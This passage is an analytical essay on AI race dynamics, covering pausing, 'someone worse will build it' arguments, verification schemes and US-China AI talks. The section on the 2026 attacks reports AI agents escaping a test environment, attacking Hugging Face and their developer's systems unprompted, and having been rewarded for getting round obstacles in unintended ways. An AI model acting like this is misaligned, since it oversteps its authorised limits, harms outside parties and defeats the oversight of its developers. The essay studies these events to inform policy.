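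The games make the dangers easier to imagine, but they can't show that competition caused the players to neglect safety. The designers built a race into every game, so the study has no games without one for comparison. The facilitators were also working from memory, and one purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A more informative study would randomly assign players to games with one developer or several and measure how much each group spent on safety. Even then, players might behave differently from real developers because they risk only losing a game.

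### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, when AI agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Nobody had told them to do either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also attacked real systems during tests.

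The reported causes of the incident have no obvious connection with competition, and a company without rivals could have made the same mistakes. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had noticed suspicious behaviour weeks earlier but decided that they did not need to stop the test. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, attributed the incident to researchers setting the agents about 200 impossible tasks.

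There is a little evidence of haste. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance, notes that staff quickly resumed training and testing the same models after only a partial fix. Competition could plausibly explain this, but so could ordinary overconfidence. Three competing companies had similar accidents, but these could be due to their similar training methods rather than the similar pressure they face.

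The attacks are much better evidence about the third danger than about the effects of competition. The agents were far from superintelligent, yet they harmed the company that built them.

They also led OpenAI to become more cautious despite competition from its rivals. It delayed Astra and paid for the new monitoring. Altman said that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), and he accepted that the change would have a downside. Companies can evidently be cautious while competing, though most of OpenAI's caution came after the accident.

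### Does safety research need the newest models?

People who favour speed can answer that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have plans that rely on AI to do some of the research. If safety and capability advance together, slowing capability would also slow safety research, so it would gain little.

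Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers need time with each model as well as access to it. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one arrives, so they learn less from it. A race also encourages companies to assign their people and their AI researchers to making models more capable rather than studying them.

They also borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Safety research raises the first level, and ordinary AI research raises the second. Tests show the developer when the second is about to overtake the first, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. Much of safety research consists of such tests, so a developer committed to racing loses much of the benefit of the research that was supposed to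 make racing safe. The tests may still be worth doing if their results persuade a government or a board to change its mind. OpenAI makes a related point when it says that studying safety can help people decide whether the whole field should slow down.

Some problems also require more than better models. Governments have to pass laws, keep dangerous systems away from criminals and persuade rivals not to attack one another. Elections, debates and negotiations take time, however good the models are.

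### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense back then". He compared studying the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so developers would have had little to do with the extra time.

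He thinks AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation. The attack on Hugging Face convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He fears such a group of agents could take over computers across the internet within six to twelve months. But current models provide excellent evidence about what goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

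This is a reasonable answer to people who accuse him of inconsistency. A month of research is probably worth more when researchers can study a system similar to the one people worry about. But the argument applies mainly to technical research. Legislators could have used extra time in 2023 to write rules and train inspectors, even if researchers could have learned little from the models available then. Rendall and colleagues also cite several 2024 studies of deception by AI systems, so by Amodei's reasoning the case for slowing down may have become strong well before September 2026. His company was building increasingly capable models during those years, which gave him a commercial reason to overlook that case.

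### Could a pause make the next step more sudden?

Another objection is that a pause would let unused computing power build up, creating what people call an *overhang*. Altman made a version of this argument in "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023), saying that building AGI sooner could make its later progress more gradual because it would have less unused computing power to exploit.

Effective compute grows tenfold each year. If governments banned larger training runs for a year and everything else continued, developers could use roughly ten times as much effective compute when the ban ended as when it began. They could then skip several generations of models that people would otherwise have had a chance to study.

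A real pause would probably build up much less unused capacity for training. Investors would have less reason to buy chips that nobody could use, and researchers would find it harder to improve algorithms without large experiments. If chip purchases and algorithmic progress both stopped completely, only cheaper hardware would add to that capacity, by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Even in the worst case, developers would only get back to where they would have been without the pause. The main loss would be experience with the models in between, which governments could reduce by making developers restart in small steps. The objection is weaker against pacing, since developers would still build and study those models.

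Altman's conduct was also hard to reconcile with the argument. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand global chip production, which would make far more computing power available to any later AI.

### Spending a lead on safety

The most attractive case for racing is that a careful leader could hurry now and slow down later, when the research matters most. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead does let the leader take more care. If Amodei is right that late research is worth more than early research, rushing through the early stages might even be sensible.

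Whether this works depends on the size of the lead. Suppose that a developer could build superintelligence in 24 months at a careful pace or in 12 months by racing. Count each month in the last quarter of the work as worth w earlier months of safety research. The careful pace gives 18 + 6w months' worth of research, and the race gives 9 + 3w. If the racer then stops for L months just before the end, it adds Lw, and it matches the careful developer only if

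L = 3 + 9/w

If a month of late research is three times as useful as a month of early research, the racer needs a six-month lead and has to use all of it. If both are equally useful, it needs a year, and even if early research is useless, it needs three months. On these figures, an American lead over China of six months or more might be enough, but it would not help a company whose nearest competitor was another American company a few weeks behind.

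The racer also has to gain the lead. If its rival speeds up as well, both may do half as much safety research and arrive at almost the same time. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes the leader's government will care about safety once it is ahead, and that the rival will wait peacefully while the leader finishes.

A leading developer must also recognise when to stop. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leader will sometimes give up time for safety, but OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks and carried on until the agents attacked another company. With a more capable system, the first unmistakable warning might come too late to help.

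## Does "if we do not, someone worse will" justify building AI?

Many people who build advanced AI agree that racing makes it more dangerous. They often defend their work by arguing that someone will build it anyway, and that if careful people refuse, only careless ones will be left. Even someone who wishes nobody were building AI could accept this argument.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explained that it trains large models itself mainly because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic accepted that this could speed up dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when other companies' public models had nearly caught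 up.

Amodei restated the case in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls the strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to prove that careful practices are possible and to give competitors reasons to copy them, rather than to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. For example, when people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He thinks Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

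Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another in this way. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. OpenAI also adopted an exception for careless rivals after Anthropic adopted one, which suggests looser rules can spread too.

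The "we" in "if we do not" can mean one company or every company in the democracies. In September Amodei wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That might be true if every company in the democracies stopped. But if Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI, Google and Meta would still be building AI, so fear of China cannot by itself justify starting one more American company.

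### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2018 Charter, saying that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better than even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed this promise among the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives.

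OpenAI has promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI before it does. The promise fits the argument well, since someone who builds AI only because the alternatives are worse should stop when a good alternative appears. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and how close it was. The promise also applies only if the rival gets close first, so a company that always believes it is slightly ahead never has to keep it.

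Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project. He instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise. Even so, a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

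### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers were debating this kind of excuse long before AI companies existed. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find work, so his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who would probably advance the research faster.

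Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's welfare. Williams thinks they would have to say that George should obviously take the job, and he thinks many people would doubt that this could be right at all.

Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover also judges actions by their consequences, so he takes the excuse seriously, but he thinks people who use it tend to overlook some consequences. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, which the keener candidate who takes the job instead might never have done. Taking the job makes weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues, and refusing it on principle has the opposite effect. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly also has to deceive people constantly, and that habit may spread beyond the laboratory.

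Glover admits that these effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still be right to accept the job. But Anthropic is well known, so its example matters more. A company that warns of catastrophe and builds AI anyway may lead others to take more care, or it may convince them that the danger can't be very serious.

### Does a careful company keep anyone out?

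In Bernard Williams's example, George would keep a keener chemist out of a weapons laboratory by taking the job himself, because there is only one job. But a new AI company usually joins the existing ones instead of replacing one of them.

A sincere, careful company can make its competitors safer and still increase the overall risk of an AI disaster by entering the field. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent without the company. If it enters, its example leads others to take more care, which lowers the risk to 17 per cent. But its entry also speeds up the whole field, which adds 4 percentage points and brings the risk to 21 per cent.

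Now suppose that any new company would speed up the field by the same amount, but that only a careful one would set a useful example. The effect of entering then depends on what would happen otherwise:

| If the careful company stays out | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody takes its place** | 20% | 21% |
| **A careless company takes its place** | 24% | 21% |
| **An equally careful company takes its place** | 21% | 21% |
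| **A careless company enters either way** | 24% | 25% |

Entering lowers the risk only if it keeps a careless company out. If a careless company would take the place with probability r, and otherwise nobody would, staying out leaves an average risk of 20 + 4r per cent. Entering is better if r is above 25 per cent.

Someone worse does sometimes step in. In 2003 the Canadian company Talisman Energy, under pressure from human rights campaigners, sold its share of an oil project that helped pay for Sudan's civil war. The buyer, an Indian state company, was less responsive to the campaigners. But Talisman was selling an existing share, which only one company could own, so its position was like George's.

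Anthropic's position is less clear. Top researchers, chips and investors' money are scarce, so it has probably kept some of them from less careful companies. But its competitors have kept growing, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) also blames their split for a race towards more powerful models. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". Nobody has measured how much, so Anthropic could belong in the second row, the fourth or somewhere in between.

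The result also depends on how much the company's example lowers the risk and how much the extra speed raises it. If the example lowered the risk by 5 points instead of 3, or the extra speed added 2 points instead of 4, entering would cut the risk from 20 to 19 per cent even if nobody would have taken the company's place.

A company's choice of how far ahead to be affects both how much it lowers risk through its example and how much it adds by speeding up the field. Amodei says that the race to the top works best for the leader but still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Suppose a company just behind the leader lowers the risk by 2 points through its example and adds 1 by speeding up the field. Its participation reduces risk by 1 point overall. If it then takes the lead and the figures become 3 and 4, its participation increases risk by 1 point overall.

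*What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, and by December 2026 it had the top-ranked model in the world. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but sincerity doesn't show that the strategy is justified, since the careful company in the example was also sincere.

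### Rotblat's reason to leave

The physicist Joseph Rotblat says he joined the work on the atomic bomb because he had convinced himself that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one, in a passage quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). He later decided that this reasoning was wrong, because Hitler in his bunker might well have ordered the destruction of London whatever retaliation the Allies threatened.

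In March 1944 General Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project. Rotblat writes in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat asked why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. Ending the war with Japan was a defensible new reason to continue, but curiosity and career concerns would have kept people at work whatever Germany was doing.

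Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, and it could not set an example at the time, because security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons and he had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. But leaving freed him to do what Glover recommends. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger.

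AI developers can say in advance what would make them leave the race. OpenAI's Charter set a condition that concerned its rivals, while Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That would be a good reason to stop, but a developer might not recognise it in time. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that signs of such a situation might be "sudden and hard to spot".

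### Nearly every developer can say it

Every AI developer except the least careful can truthfully say that a less careful one would carry on without it. If they all accept this as a reason to build, they will all build, and the argument will have excused nearly every developer.

Each company can also say that it speeds up the field too little to matter. Glover answers this excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have doubts, so each instead takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, but each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, even though no villager could detect what any one bandit took. By the same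 reasoning, a company that brings dangerous AI a few days closer is responsible for those days.

A developer can reply that an argument is not false just because careless people can also use it. Glover accepts a similar reply to the question "what if everyone did that?" Someone deciding alone should decide based on what others will actually do. A country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did so might be destroyed if no others did.

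The argument that someone worse will build AI is weaker when a rule would hold everyone back, because nobody worse could then take over. A developer whose only reason to build AI is that others would build it anyway should therefore welcome such a rule. Amodei has proposed laws that would limit the pace of AI development, but he opposes stopping altogether, partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits and believes it can be made safe. Those reasons for building AI would apply even if there were no careless rival.

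### Who estimates the benefit?

The people who judge whether their company makes the world safer may become rich or famous if they conclude that it does. Euronews quotes a blog post in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things".

Even honest mistakes can lead founders to start AI companies that raise the risk. Suppose that another company would raise it by 1 point, and that founders' estimates of this effect are equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to 3 points in either direction. A third of founders will wrongly conclude that their company would lower the risk, and those founders will go ahead. If self-interest also makes every estimate 2 points more favourable, two-thirds will reach that conclusion.

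People inside a company may also easily overlook their own part in the race. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought the company's strategy led to "an accelerated race", but guessed that Anthropic's decision-makers felt the race was out of their control. The commenter wanted the company to make slowing it down a top priority.

A developer with mixed motives may still be right that someone worse would build AI, just as George's need for a salary doesn't make the older chemist wrong about the other candidate. Developers can also let outsiders check some of their claims, and Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have much the same access as employees. These evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, but not what other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed. To judge that, outsiders should give more weight to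 signs that competitors have become more careful than to Anthropic's own estimate.

### Whose disaster would it be?

Williams's deeper objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the figures. In his other famous example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty.

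Williams objects to treating Pedro's killings as simply a result of Jim's choice, because Pedro has aims of his own and nobody makes him shoot. He does not say that Jim must refuse, but he thinks that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does". If Jim refused and the captain said this left him no alternative, Williams writes, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". Likewise, a careless rival does not force a careful company to build AI, and a company that caused a disaster could not blame the rival for it.

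Glover replies that someone who refuses in order to keep their hands clean may be leaving other people to suffer for it. He discusses Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle, but thinks we can admire someone's character without agreeing with their decision. If Jim said that he could not bring himself to shoot, he would be showing a good quality that had too much influence on him. If he explained that he was protecting his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, he would be thinking too much about his own virtue.

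Two differences weaken Jim's case as a precedent for building AI. Jim knows that nineteen people will live if he accepts, and the captives are begging him to accept. An AI company doesn't know whether entering the race will save anyone, and most of the people it puts at risk have never had a say.

A person can also give extra weight to the harm they cause while still counting the harm they fail to prevent. In the second row of the table, the careful company adds 4 points of risk by entering and speeding up the field, but it also prevents the 4 points that the careless company would have added and removes another 3 through its example. Someone who thinks that causing harm is one and a half times as bad as failing to prevent it would enter, because 4 × 1.5 = 6 is less than 7, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad would stay out, because 4 × 2 = 8 is more than 7. In the other three rows,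 entering does not reduce the risk, so a company that wanted only to make AI safer would have no reason to enter, whether it agreed with Williams or with Glover.

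## Can competing AI developers and states agree to slow down?

In September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies compete for the same customers, both said that AI should advance more slowly. Neither can slow the field alone, and a deal between them would leave out every other developer, including all of China's. But people have given up useful technologies for long periods many times, which weakens the argument some make that agreement is hopeless because nobody does so.

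### Technologies people have held back

Katja Grace lists examples of technologies that people have restricted or delayed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, although the bacteria killed about half a million people a year. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, biologists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of this moratorium with rules requiring stricter precautions for more dangerous work.

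Editing the genes of human embryos is perhaps Grace's best example. It might eventually make a country's people healthier and more productive, yet hardly any country pursues it, and they didn't need a treaty to hold back. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

These cases show that restraint sometimes happens, but most involved technologies that were easier to hold back than AI would be. A gene-edited child takes twenty years to grow up, so a country loses little by waiting, whereas AI companies earn billions of dollars now. The biologists had few investors waiting for their results. Nuclear and biological weapons are more like AI because rivals wanted them for security, and the record of restraint with them is mixed. Grace herself wonders whether countries gave up some of these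 weapons because they weren't very useful.

### What an agreement has to contain

The parties first need a limit that they can measure. Governments can count the many specialised chips needed to train a model, but nobody can measure its intelligence that way. California's law begins to apply at 10²⁶ training operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a developer would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach that threshold. Together they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes. A state could hide a building of that size only with difficulty.

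Counting chips gets harder with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10,000 chips after one year and about 3,200 after two. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit on chips or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe than chips are.

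Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. They would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a banned project, inspectors who checked 300 would find at least one of those chips 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only for chips that the inspectors know about, so they would also have to track new chips from the factory, which is easier because very few factories can make the most advanced ones.

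A developer will worry that inspectors might steal its models, especially if they work for a rival government. Rivals have accepted similar intrusions before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They checked what left the factories without seeing most of what happened inside. AI inspectors would need a similarly limited way to check, such as a computer that compares the records on site and reports only whether they match.

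The parties must also be able to respond to cheating before it succeeds. Suppose two countries slow to half their usual speed and one secretly returns to full speed. Every month, it gains half a month of normal progress on the other. If inspectors take four months to notice and the honest country takes two more to speed up again, the cheater has gained three months. That would be tolerable if a decisive lead takes years, but perhaps not if AI is about to start rapidly improving itself. An agreement made early can therefore work with slower inspections than one made at the last moment.

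### Pausing alone

A developer can avoid all these difficulties by stopping without an agreement, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

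These pauses did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that stops completely for eleven days falls about 7 per cent behind where it would have been. A company with close rivals can evidently accept a loss that small to repair a serious fault. But OpenAI restarted once it had dealt with its own problem, so we can learn little from the pauses about whether a company would hold back for a year in the hope that others would follow.

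Anthropic has argued that a longer pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the deliberation it lacks. This is mostly right if competitors are a few weeks behind. A lone pause can still do some good by showing that the laboratory is serious about slowing down. That matters in a stag hunt, where each side will slow down if it expects the other to.

### Agreements among companies

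On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reports that the letter later passed 1,300 signatures. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The letter's approach has an advantage over an immediate pause because it lets governments develop inspection methods before deciding whether to slow down.

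Amodei's September essay took its title from the same idea and proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company lets outside experts work inside it with access much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
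- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that these steps need not happen in order. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman replied in a post that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). It was an achievement for two rivals to make the same promise within hours, but this was the easiest of the three steps, because an evaluator who only observes does not delay a company at all.

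Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. He also points out that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. His objection to the evaluators is fair as long as their only power is to publish what they find. But they could still supply evidence that a later law would need, and a company that threw them out would be admitting that something was wrong.

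An agreement between AI developers to slow down also raises a legal problem. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they make, and a good motive is no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competing on price, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. There is good reason for this strictness, because competitors can coordinate the pace of a technology at the public's expense. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of doing so by conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled by promising to stop.

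Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Companies can probably share test methods and accident reports without much legal risk, but agreeing on when to release the next model is far riskier. The simplest solution is for the government to set the limit, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

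The Trump administration chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September the president and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

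| Who does the checking | What they do |
|---|---|
| **The company's developers and safety staff** | Monitor models during training and use, including for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and prevent unintended hacking |
| **A separate team inside the company** | Check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** | Assess whether the controls work |
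| **Independent members of the board** | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that the company acts on them |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

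An outside auditor might have helped at OpenAI. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started to hack outside systems. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may build, and the accord creates no legal duties. A company that discovered a competitor was cheating could complain, but nobody would have to act. Companies can therefore sign the accord without trusting each other very much, because they are agreeing only to be careful while they race.

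In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also give the government power to block risky training and set a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If AI would otherwise produce a new generation every four months, a 90-day wait would stretch that to seven months. If a generation came to take only two weeks, the same wait would make development more than seven times slower. The rule would therefore slow development most when progress was fastest and people had the least time to notice a mistake.

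### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that great powers will rely on promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that comes close to letting a rival dominate the world. A state might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

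They argue that MAIM already describes the situation, since data centres are easy to damage, and that governments should make that situation more stable. They want both sides to be clear about what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that neither side attacks a harmless project by mistake. As part of a larger strategy that includes deterrence, CAIS, the centre Hendrycks founded, also recommended keeping advanced chips away from hostile groups and states, and requiring technology that verifies each chip's location.

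The threat works only if the rival can both find the project and cripple it. Suppose China has a 70 per cent chance of noticing an American project in time and an 80 per cent chance of stopping it if it does. The project then fails 56 per cent of the time and succeeds 44 per cent. If America would lose half as much from a failure as it would gain from success, the gamble is worth taking, because 0.44 is more than 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28. With a 95 per cent chance of each, the project would succeed only about 10 per cent of the time and the gamble would not be worth taking. Better inspection therefore makes the threat more effective as well as less likely to misfire.

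A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research advances in small steps, and nobody knows which step would give a project a decisive advantage. A government might attack too late, or might attack an ordinary commercial data centre and start a war. Sabotage also only delays a project, since its owner can rebuild it and will then hide it better. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more persuasive as a reason to negotiate than as a deterrent. Two governments that each expect the other to destroy a secret project have less to gain from starting one, so they give up less by signing a treaty.

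### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An analyst in Global Times was suspicious of American calls to slow down, but Chinese officials were willing to talk. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" between the two countries' trade negotiators, who discussed AI a few days before Xi Jinping visited Washington.

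At the end of that visit in September, the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis and scheduled a dialogue about AI for November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

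The channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and shut down a Chinese hospital. The Chinese government might think this was an attack. An American official might prevent a crisis by calling at once, explaining what had happened and helping to stop the agents. The two countries would not need much trust to cooperate in this way, because both lose if they mistake an accident for an attack.

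In October officials were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI an outcome of Trump and Xi's next meeting (The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day Trump opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

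The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer thought about an order or just approved the computer's recommendation.

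By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far the two countries have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions, none of which limits how quickly either develops AI.

### Asking for restraint while withholding chips

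Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Amodei wants to seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". The meeting still went ahead, so export controls don't prevent all cooperation. But the leaders didn't agree to anything that would require either country to give up much, and a limit on AI development would.

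The Cold War offers some support for Amodei's combination. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. In 1972, while these controls were in force, the two superpowers signed treaties that limited nuclear missiles and defences against them. The Soviet Union could accept these limits because it already had plenty of missiles, so the treaties did not require it to remain behind in the weapons they covered.

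A treaty to slow AI development might freeze each country's present share of computing power. This would make China's disadvantage permanent, since OpenAI alone may have 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. Equal limits would be easier for China to accept but would require America to give up most of its lead.

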